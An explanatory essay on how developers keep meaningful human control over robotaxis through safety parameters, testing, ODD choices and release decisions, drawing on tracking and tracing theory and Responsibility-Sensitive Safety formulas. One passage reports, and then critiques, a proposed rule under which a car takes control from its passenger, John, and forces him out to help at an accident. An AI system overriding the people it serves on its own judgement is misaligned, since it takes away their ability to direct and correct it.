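# Meaningful human control over autonomous vehicles: what developers control through safety parameters, testing and deployment decisions

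## What does a driverless car decide for itself, and what is settled beforehand?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that can drive on public roads without a person steering, accelerating or braking. Onboard computers do this using data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The best-known examples in 2026 are robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app and which arrive with nobody at the wheel.

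During a ride, a robotaxi's software determines how much room to leave beside a parked car and how early to brake for a pedestrian. People decided beforehand how cautious the software should be, how much testing it needed and which streets it may run on. Philosophers and engineers say a system is under *meaningful human control* when it responds to people's moral reasons and somebody can answer for what it does. They disagree about whether choices made in advance can provide this kind of control.

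### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard with six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 feature handles both while the person watches the road. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on. At Level 3 a person must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions its designers planned for, and Level 5 has no such conditions. SAE International uses the term *automated driving system* (ADS) only for Levels 3 to 5.

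The line between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for questions of control. Below it are driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise. For example, traffic jam assist, described in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead in a motorway jam, but the driver must monitor the road throughout. About half the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

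Some Teslas need a human driver and others don't, which confuses people. Private owners must stay attentive and remain fully responsible for the driving, as the enthusiast site Teslarati notes in *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis in Texas carry no supervising driver. Its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area do, because California's rules require one, as Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The brand of a car therefore doesn't determine whether a human is driving it. SAE International assigns a level to whichever feature is running at the time, based on the role that the design gives each party. A person who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is negligent but is still the driver.

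Level 3 has fared badly. Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 system that let drivers look away from the road in dense motorway traffic and good weather, provided they could take back control at ten seconds' notice. The company dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026. The IEA describes a wider industry shift towards more capable Level 2 systems for private cars, though interest in Level 3 is still growing in China. Returning control to the driver is an obvious difficulty. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites takeover times from 2 to 26 seconds.

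Robotaxis avoid the handover by working at Level 4, which limits them to certain conditions. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, areas, speeds, times and weather they designed the system for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* defines the ODD as when and where a feature should function.

As of late 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and the Hyundai-backed Motional run smaller services. Three Chinese operators, Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, came next after Waymo in a June ranking that Axios covered in *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), when Waymo was selling more than 500,000 trips a week. Apollo Go also carries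 passengers in Dubai without a driver, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026).

### Passing a parked van

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a two-lane city street and a delivery van has stopped in its lane. The van hides part of a pedestrian crossing just beyond it. A human driver would slow down, look, edge out and go. An automated driving system (ADS) gets past by repeating four steps many times a second.

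The first step is **perception**, in which the software turns raw sensor readings into a description of the street: a stationary van twenty metres ahead, an oncoming cyclist, and a patch of pavement and crossing that no sensor can reach. It also has to work out whether the van is parked or waiting in a queue, since pulling out around a queue would be a mistake. The software does all of this while the car is driving, but people decided beforehand which sensors the car carries and where they sit, and those choices limit what it can detect. The IEA reports that Waymo's first commercial robotaxi used 40 sensors and that the company has since cut the number, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. People also chose the example images from which the software learned to recognise vans, and they set the confidence level required before it treats a blurry shape as a person.

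The next step is **prediction**, in which the software estimates what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably keep going straight, and the van's door might open. A pedestrian who may be standing behind the van is harder to predict, because the sensors can't detect anyone there. The software will allow for that pedestrian only if engineers programmed it to treat hidden spaces as possibly occupied, or trained it on enough scenes in which somebody walked out of one. The software makes new estimates as it drives, but people decided long before whether it would make them and how many seconds ahead they would cover.

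In **planning**, the software compares the car's options, such as waiting behind the van, creeping past it, or swinging wide at normal speed. It scores each option for collision risk, legality, comfort and delay, then picks the best-scoring one that breaks no fixed limit. Human choices show most plainly at this stage. Suppose the software estimates a 3 per cent chance that someone will step out. If engineers have set it to slow to walking pace whenever that chance exceeds 2 per cent, the car crawls past the van. If they have set the threshold at 5 per cent, it keeps its speed. (Real systems are more complicated, and these figures are only illustrative.) The software estimates the chance during the drive, but engineers chose the threshold beforehand, without this particular van in mind.

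The last step is **actuation**, in which the software converts the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes, and corrects them as the car responds to a slope or a wet surface. Engineers have already limited how sharply the car may turn and how hard it may brake in ordinary driving, and decided what happens if a brake fails to respond.

The cycle then repeats, and nobody at the company knows that any of this is happening. If a child does appear, the next round of perception should detect the child within a fraction of a second, and the car changes its plan.

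Here, *real-time logic* means the computation in these four steps, and a *safety parameter* is any value, limit, weight or rule that people set before the drive and that affects how cautiously the car behaves. In the example, the 2 per cent threshold is a safety parameter and the 3 per cent estimate is an output of real-time logic. The division is less clear in practice, because some developers train one large model to handle most of the processing from sensor input to steering, and nobody may have written down a threshold for it.

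### The decisions that come before the drive

The table below lists the choices behind that manoeuvre in roughly the order they are made. Companies publish little about who approves each one, so the right-hand column shows a typical division of labour rather than any one firm's practice.

| Decision | What it settles about the van | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Design goals | How much delay the company will accept in exchange for caution | Executives, with safety and product leads |
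| Safety parameters | The gap beside the van, the speed past a hidden crossing | Engineers and safety staff |
| Training data | How many scenes of people emerging from behind vans the software learns from | Machine-learning engineers |
| Testing | Which scenes like this one the software must handle, and how reliably | Test engineers, with a pass mark from safety staff |
| Release | Whether this version of the software may carry passengers | Executives, on the advice of safety staff |
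| Choice of ODD | Whether the car drives down this street at all, and whether it does so at night or in rain | Executives and operations managers, within limits from engineers |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone looks at the recording if the car passes too close | Operations and safety staff |
| Updates | Whether the gap changes afterwards, for every car at once | Engineers, followed by another release decision |

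Developers repeat these steps as the software and the service change. An update needs testing and release like any other version. A company has some operational design domain (ODD) in mind from the first day of design and revisits it each time the service grows. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an area of about 20 square miles. By December 2026 the area had reached 690 square miles, according to Teslarati, and highways had yet to be added.

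Uber, Lucid and Nuro are releasing their joint robotaxi programme in stages, and at each stage somebody had to judge that the evidence from the last one was good enough. According to Lautier's *Uber, Lucid et Nuro vont retirer les opérateurs derrière leurs taxis autonomes*, the three companies announced the programme in July 2025 and began road tests that December with a person behind the wheel. California granted them a driverless permit in May 2026, and in November they removed the safety operator in four Silicon Valley cities. Rides for employees come next, and the companies aim to admit the public in early 2027, a date Lautier suspects is optimistic. Companies move through these stages at different speeds. The chief executive of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng said in November that his robotaxi service had gone from a safety operator behind the wheel to none in eight months, according to the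 Global Times.

The same programme makes it harder to say who the developer is. Lucid builds the cars, Nuro supplies the driving system, and Uber runs the app and looks after the passengers. *Developer* here means the company that builds and releases the ADS, which is probably Nuro, but all three could plausibly be involved in a decision to open a new district.

Within a single company, the public mostly sees the senior people. On an earnings call in October 2026, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Dallas would be the next city for the Cybercab, the company's taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Public rides began there on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). From this we know who announced the choice of Dallas, but not who judged the software ready for the city, or on what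 evidence.

Developers do not decide alone where their cars run. Waymo's passengers in Los Angeles can now ride to Torrance and Manhattan Beach but not to the city's main airport, where the company is still in talks with officials. Some officials in San Diego have asked the state for more say over when and where robotaxis may run, the Los Angeles Times reports. A service area can therefore be smaller than the ODD the engineers had in mind, and its edge may reflect a permit or a business plan as much as a judgement about safety. When Motional began driverless rides in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026, it left out the airport and the highways, according to CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. Its chief executive attributed the choice of area to rider demand.

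### Two senses of control

In everyday speech, the person in control of a car is the one physically driving it. Calvert and colleagues call this *operational control* and define it as the ability to interact with the vehicle's actuators, the parts that steer, propel and brake it. No human has operational control of Motional's taxis. Remote staff can tell a car to avoid a road, but they never drive it.

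People also control things by deciding in advance how those things will behave. Someone who sets a thermostat to 19 degrees controls the bedroom temperature while asleep. The thermostat regulates only one variable, and its owner knows exactly what it will do at 18 degrees. Developers claim similar control over their cars, but on a far larger scale and with far less certainty about the result, since no engineer knows exactly what an ADS will do at every van it encounters.

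*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) draws a similar distinction in American policy on weapons and vehicles. *Direct control* concerns how far a system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override it. *Indirect control* is the level of trust one can have in the system's performance. The second definition seems slightly off, because trust should be a result of good control, and a passenger can trust a car she had no part in shaping. But the paper also discusses *control-by-design*, and the measures it covers under the Pentagon's weapons policy, such as hardware and software verification and realistic testing, are close to what a robotaxi developer does before release.

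Design can involve more human judgement than operational control. Firlej and Taeihagh cite an example from international talks on autonomous weapons, in which the American delegation described an operator who has control over every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button, by reflex, to approve whatever strike the machine recommends. That operator exercises hardly any judgement. A team that spends a month arguing about how slowly a car should pass a hidden crossing may exercise much more, even though none of its members will be there when the car does it.

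The development team chose how the car should handle a type of situation without seeing the particular street, and may have failed to imagine the one feature of it that matters. Calvert and colleagues hold that meaningful human control can exist without operational control under certain conditions. For the team's earlier choices to provide enough control when nobody has operational control, they would have to make the car's behaviour respond to the reasons people care about, such as not risking a child's life to save ten seconds. There would also have to be someone who can fairly be held responsible when the car gets it wrong.

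## What does meaningful human control require when nobody is driving?

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from a debate about weapons. In the early 2010s, campaigners and diplomats began to worry about robots that would choose and attack targets without human input after launch. Article 36, a British campaign group, argued that humans, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments and scholars adopted the phrase, partly because "control" sounded more exact than the older phrase, a human "in the loop". But nobody had said in detail what it meant, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

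Their paper presented a theory and, in its last pages, applied it to self-driving cars. Much of the later work on cars builds on it. Most of that work, including some of the criticism, also comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, so agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

Philosophers had their own reason to want such a theory, which Andreas Matthias in 2004 called the *responsibility gap*. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) summarise his argument that we can fairly blame someone for a harm only if she could to some extent predict and control what happened. A machine that learns from data may do things that its makers could neither predict nor control, so when it hurts someone, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

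Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Those who take them seriously find meaningful human control attractive because engineers could design systems to meet it and so prevent the gaps. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that the gaps can affect more than blame. People may also lose the ability to explain to a victim or a public body what a system did, or the sense of duty that would have made them prevent the harm.

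### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why the simplest safeguard, keeping a person somewhere in the process, doesn't guarantee control. The person may be able to affect some parts of the process but not the parts that matter most morally. They may have too little information, or only one button to press, like a weapons operator who approves every strike by reflex. Even someone whose actions decide the outcome may be unable to react properly in the circumstances, or may not know what the machine can do.

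Giving someone the legal title of operator doesn't help much, because criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company could put an attendant in every robotaxi with an emergency stop button but no way to tell what the sensors had missed. She would be in the loop, but it would be unfair to blame her for a crash, and a court might well refuse to.

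So human presence isn't sufficient for control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it isn't necessary either. They drew on the literature on free will to explain what control does require.

### Guidance control

Philosophers have long argued about whether people can be responsible for their actions, given that every action has causes that go back before the person was born. *Compatibilists* believe they can, because responsibility depends on being able to respond to reasons and doesn't require a special power to escape the chain of causes. This view suits a theory of machines because, if responsibility did require a special human power, handing any decision to a computer might be enough to end it.

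In an influential compatibilist theory published in 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action when she has *guidance control* over it. This requires the mental process that produced the action to be *moderately reason-responsive*, meaning that when she acts from that process, she would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Somebody with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go out, but be unable to. We don't blame her, because the process that keeps her inside doesn't respond to reasons.

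The process also has to be her own. She must have taken responsibility for it, which means she sees that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly judge her for them. A brainwashed person doesn't meet this condition, even if she reasons well. Someone who tosses a coin to decide something important does meet it, because she knew the coin was random and can't blame it afterwards.

The coin toss is the closest of these cases to automation, because the person leaves the decision to a device and still has to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and treat an automated system as part of the process by which people act. On this view, a developer and its cars form one decision process, and we can examine whether that process responds to reasons and whether anybody owns it.

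Fischer and Ravizza wanted to know whom we may blame, and their standard is fairly low. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it, the process must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but need only act on them in some. A driver who knows she should slow down near schools and mostly doesn't is still responsible for speeding, but a car that slowed for children only some of the time would be dangerous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore ask for a "sufficient" level of responsiveness, which varies with the setting and must be chosen by someone.

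### Tracking: would the car behave differently?

The *tracking condition* takes its name from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You go to make coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two men. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

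Nozick concluded that a true belief is knowledge only if you wouldn't hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense, since a different temperature would have produced a different reading.

Machines can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

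In their theory, a system's behaviour must vary with the morally relevant facts, such as whether children are present. It must also vary with the relevant moral reasons of human beings, so that if those reasons were different, the system would act differently. They add that the system must do this "demonstrably and verifiably", so a company can't simply claim that its system does.

We can test the factual half by asking whether the robotaxi that has to pass a delivery van hiding a pedestrian crossing would slow down if children were nearby, but not if the same street had no children. Seeing it slow down on a street full of children isn't enough, because it may be responding to something else. If children in the training footage mostly appeared next to school buses, the car may have learned to slow down for buses, and it would then keep its speed when a child comes out from behind a van with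 no bus nearby.

The other half is whether the cars' behaviour changes when the developer's decisions do. Suppose its safety staff decide that saving ten seconds isn't worth even a small risk to a child. If engineers have set a threshold for slowing to walking pace, they can lower it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and every car that gets the update will slow down for more vans. If the behaviour comes from one large trained model, they may have to change the training data and then test whether the cars have become more careful. A car can pass one half and fail the other. It might detect children very well while its engineers have no reliable way to make it more cautious, or it might have a threshold that is easy to adjust but depends on a bad estimate of who is behind the van.

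The theory requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose. They may be those of designers, programmers or legislators, even where the system ignores its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes follow unwritten conventions between road users, but needn't follow one driver's peculiar reading of them. A robotaxi that won't run a red light for a late passenger is therefore still under human control. But "always" may be too strong, because passing a stopped van can mean crossing a solid centre line, and somebody then has to decide whether the rule or the flow of traffic matters more.

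Developers can also satisfy the condition by changing where the car drives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. It might still be under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane where it never met them. A company does something similar when it restricts a car's operational design domain (ODD).

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control is necessary for an acceptable system but not sufficient. They describe a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what she wants for the reasons she has, and she is plainly guilty. A developer that knowingly set its cars to pass too close to cyclists would control them in the same way.

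### Tracing: can somebody answer for it?

A drunk driver who causes a serious crash may be unable to respond to reasons at all at that moment, and so lack guidance control. We still hold him responsible because he chose to drink earlier, knowing that he would drive and what might follow. His responsibility *traces* back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

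Philosophers usually apply this idea to one person at two times. For automated systems, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to several people and a machine. Their example is an airline pilot using a collision avoidance system. He has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to, and if he neglects this and later can't act as he should, he may be to blame. But he can't inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. When one of them has failed, the responsibility shifts to that person.

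The *tracing condition* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these descriptions:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects because of her role.

Meaningful human control requires the same person to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Nobody in this case has done anything outrageous, but there is still a responsibility gap. The same gap could arise at a robotaxi company if the engineers know that the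 cameras work poorly in low sun but think the launch date is up to the executives, while the executives are ready to answer for the launch but think the cameras are fine.

The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easier to meet, because an executive who left the test report unread was still in a position to understand it. That seems right when we are deciding whether to blame her. But tracing is also meant to ensure that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, and she can't act on warnings in a report she hasn't read.

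Delft researchers have also tried to put a number on tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a table, devised in 2019, that covers four aspects: operational control of the vehicle, the involvement of a human, that person's ability to understand and use the system, and her grasp of her own moral responsibility. Assessors give each candidate a mark on a six-point scale for each aspect. They keep the highest mark that any human gets for an aspect, then work down the list carrying forward the lowest result so far. If *s(i, k)* is person *i*'s mark on aspect *k*, the final score is

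min over *k* of [ max over *i* of *s(i, k)* ].

Using the best mark for each aspect is a flaw that matters for companies, because the marks can come from different people. If the engineers get top marks for understanding and low marks for responsibility, and the executives get the reverse, the table shows excellent tracing even though no single person scores well on both. Taking each person's lower mark first, and then the best of those, would expose the gap.

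### Near and distant reasons

A single movement of a car can have many reasons behind it. A driver steers right because she intends to leave the motorway, because she is going home, and because she wants to sleep well before work. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. The intention to steer right is at the near, or *proximal*, end, and the plan to get home is further off. Laws, social norms and the values behind them are at the distant, or *distal*, end. Distal reasons are usually more complex and tend to belong to someone other than the driver, such as a government that expresses its reasons through laws.

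The scale orders reasons but doesn't measure elapsed time. In the authors' example, a vehicle on Mars receives its steering commands after a delay of about 14 minutes. The controller's intention to avoid a crater is still a near reason, because no other reason comes between it and the movement of the wheels.

They use the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance feature switched on drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car responded very well to the driver's near intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it responded badly to his more distant reason, which was to arrive alive. It didn't detect the lorry, and it didn't slow down and pull over when he failed to react to its warnings.

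Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more human control. Better automation can increase control if it makes the vehicle respond better to the reasons that matter. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for a robotaxi developer, because it means that automating a driver's task doesn't always reduce control, but it doesn't show that any particular robotaxi responds to those reasons better than a driver would.

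When reasons conflict, there has to be a way to choose between them. The authors illustrate this with a simple rule, under which the car follows the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a man called John is relaxing in his self-driving car when it comes to the scene of an accident. He wants to go home and grabs the wheel. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plans.

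They acknowledge that the rule favours safety and law over individual freedom, and say designers could choose a different one. It can also go wrong in ordinary cases. A passenger who suddenly feels ill wants the taxi to stop now, which conflicts with her earlier plan to reach the airport. Read literally, the rule would keep the car driving. The scale can't identify such cases or determine what the car should do, so somebody at the company has to do both.

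### Which reasons count?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count intentions, plans, norms and values as reasons. Veluwenkamp objects that strictly speaking these aren't reasons, and that the tracking condition is ambiguous as a result. A *motivating* reason is whatever moves a person to act, typically a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

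The difference between motivating and normative reasons could lead to deaths on the road. Suppose engineers believe that hardly anyone uses a certain crossing at night, so they let their cars keep their speed there. They don't know that nurses from a nearby hospital cross there when their shift ends at eleven. A car that tracks the engineers' motivating reasons will repeat their mistake, while one that tracks the normative reasons will slow down for the nurses.

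Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, the ones that really count, because guidance control does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, above all her craving, but she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. His argument is convincing, but it casts doubt on the earlier claim about bad goals. The weapon in the unlawful attack responded to the commander's actual reasons, which were bad. If tracking means responding to normative reasons, the weapon fails the condition, and so do the cars that pass too close to cyclists.

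He then raises the problem of whose reasons these are. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, treat all moral reasons as *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. If a child might be hurt, the engineer, the regulator and the passenger all have the same reason to want the car to slow down. If so, we can't work out who is responsible for a car's failure from which reasons it tracks, although supporters of the theory had hoped we could.

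Veluwenkamp sees three solutions. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would contradict much of moral philosophy. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they could no longer rely on theories of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. He prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that. This works well for a developer. Whether the car responds to the danger to a child then depends on how it behaves, and whether anyone can be held responsible for that behavior depends on what people at the company knew and which roles they had.

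### Must someone decide at the time?

Some critics of autonomous weapons deny that people can control a machine if they are absent when it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view of Peter Asaro and others that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. This view has some appeal because an operator at the time can look at the actual building and the people around it, unlike someone who planned the mission a week earlier.

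Mark Roorda took the opposite view. He argued that commanders keep control without an operator at the moment of attack if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. They will then use it only where it can carry out their intentions. If a commander deploys it elsewhere, its behaviour can be traced to that choice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't have to be close in space or time, but they disagree that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before sending out an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it would be used, the chance that an enemy will tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. A procedure can require her to consider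 all this without making her able to. The same goes for an executive who signs off a robotaxi launch in a new city. Her signature shows that the company followed its process, but not that she understood how the cars behave in that city's traffic.

The demand for a near-time decision fits cars less well than weapons. A person can approve an attack because it is a single act aimed at somebody, whereas driving is a continuous stream of small adjustments, nearly all of them harmless. Anyone who had to approve each adjustment would soon be pressing a button by reflex. A milder version would have the car ask a remote worker before an unusual manoeuvre, such as driving around a crash scene. This can work when the car can stop and wait, but there is no time to ask when a child steps off the pavement.

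Applied strictly, then, the near-time view would rule out driverless cars. Some people would accept that, but those who wouldn't still need to answer its defenders' objection that the developer never saw the particular street.

### Turning the theory into practice

Several papers try to turn this definition into something engineers can build to. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose four properties. The first is a *moral* ODD, which extends the ODD to set out where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. The second is that humans and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. The third is that nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The fourth is that companies log decisions so that an investigator can trace a harmful event back to the human choices behind it.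 They acknowledge that this may be a stricter requirement than the original tracing condition. If a robotaxi passed a pedestrian too closely, for example, its developer would have to be able to show who set the gap and who approved the release.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws nine principles from work on weapons, cars and healthcare. They apply to any autonomous system, so the examples in the right-hand column only illustrate how a robotaxi company might follow them.

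| Principle | What a robotaxi company might do |
|---|---|
| Distinguish distal from proximal control | Separate what engineers and regulators settle in advance from what remote staff can do during a ride |
| Tracing | Make sure that someone knows the software's limits and knows that she answers for it |
| Tracking | Check that the cars act as people find acceptable, and let outsiders challenge their behaviour |
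| Look at the whole system | Examine the roads, staff and rules along with the car |
| Use the concept for design and evaluation | Judge cars in service by the standard that guided their design |
| Distal and proximal updating | Change the software after a bad manoeuvre, and let remote staff learn from experience |
| Involve a broad range of people | Consult cyclists and city officials before a launch |
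| Define the roles of human and machine | Tell remote staff exactly which decisions are theirs |
| Redundancy | Provide a second safeguard in case the first one fails |

Calvert notes that the theory didn't previously include redundancy. His principle of updating is harder to accept in full. *Distal updating* is a deliberate change by designers or regulators, and it clearly gives people more control. But his *proximal updating* includes software that learns from its own experience, and Matthias's original worry was that learning machines behave in ways their makers can't foresee. A car that retrains itself might become safer while its developer understands it less, which would improve tracking but weaken tracing.

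Researchers have begun to run experiments, mostly on drivers. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a driving simulator with a partly automated car. The car held its speed at 50 km/h on a rural road and helped steer while they overtook slower traffic. In one mode, the driver and the software applied force to the steering wheel together. In the other, the software gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough and took it back after the driver stopped pushing. On every automated run, the software failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene.

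After each run, the drivers rated, among other things, whether the car had understood their intentions. The more their steering force conflicted with the software's, the less understood they felt. In their comments, drivers said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions increased it. George and colleagues call the results preliminary, since the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. The ratings also measure how control feels, which doesn't establish whether the car is driving safely.

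Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners that provides smaller-scale evidence about tracing. The examiners thought that nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure that buyers understood the driver-assistance features in their cars.

Robotaxi passengers don't steer, so a similar experiment on a driverless service would have to start with the developer. Researchers could ask its safety staff how cautiously the cars should pass a hidden crossing, have the engineers change the relevant setting, and check whether the cars then drove as the staff intended.

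## What do safety parameters settle, and what do they leave to the software?

Suppose the safety staff at a robotaxi company want its cars to pass crossings hidden from the sensors more cautiously. Engineers could change four kinds of safety parameter. They could cap speed at walking pace near these crossings, make the planner give more weight to pedestrian risk relative to delay, lower the estimated chance of a pedestrian at which the car slows down, or switch the whole fleet to a gentler driving style. These parameters differ in how much they fix in advance and how easily anyone can check the result.

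### Four kinds of parameter

A *hard limit* or rule excludes certain actions, whatever advantage they might bring. Examples are a top speed, a minimum gap and a ban on crossing a solid line. Limits are easy to check afterwards because the car either broke one or didn't. They are also inflexible, so a car that may never cross a solid line will wait behind a broken-down lorry until someone moves it. Developers may let a limit give way when every available option would break it.

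A *weight* is a number that sets how much one consideration counts against another when the planner scores its options. The *cost function* is the formula that adds these considerations up, and the planner picks the option with the lowest cost. Doubling the weight on a cyclist's risk doesn't rule out any option, but the cars will usually leave cyclists more room. Engineers can't tell how much more until they run the software, because that depends on what else the car could do on that street.

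A *threshold* is the value an estimate must reach before the car acts, such as the 2 per cent chance that somebody is standing behind the delivery van. Other settings delay action. In 2018, Uber's test cars held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company worried about false alarms. A car that brakes sharply for every plastic bag may cause a crash behind it.

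A *driving profile* is a named set of settings, such as "Chill" or "Hurry", that together change speed, lane changes and other driving behavior. The owner of a private car usually picks the profile without seeing the numbers behind it, while a robotaxi company can choose it for everyone.

The kinds overlap, since a profile is made up of the others and a very large weight works almost like a ban.

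### A safe distance as a formula

The best-known attempt to turn careful driving into hard limits is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of rules from Mobileye, a driver-assistance company. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They based them on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could hurt others.

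No developer can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and it can avoid that position only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. They express this in five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

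The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. The formula assumes a bad case in which the car in front brakes hard without warning, while the car behind goes on accelerating until it responds, and then brakes:

gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols mean the following:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
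- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car allows for in the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the distance it needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping.

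Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or 40.4 metres. If engineers decide they can count on their car to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term drops to 36.75 and the gap to 22.0 metres. Changing this one assumption about brakes nearly halves the gap, with no change to the sensors or the planner.

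Other assumptions affect the gap about as much. With the original braking figures, a one-second response time would increase it to 56.5 metres.

Whether 22 metres is enough depends on the car's actual brakes and tyres. If they can manage only 4 m/s², and everything else is as bad as the formula allows for, the rear car will hit the stationary car in front at about 44 km/h. The engineers' choice of 6 m/s² would have contributed substantially to that crash, although none of them chose to follow that car.

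The software makes the other driving decisions. While the gap to the car ahead is large enough, it may follow, overtake, change lanes or turn off. If the gap becomes too short, the car must brake at a rate of at least b_min once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to work with any kind of planner, so a company could use them to check the output of a planner that it had trained rather than written.

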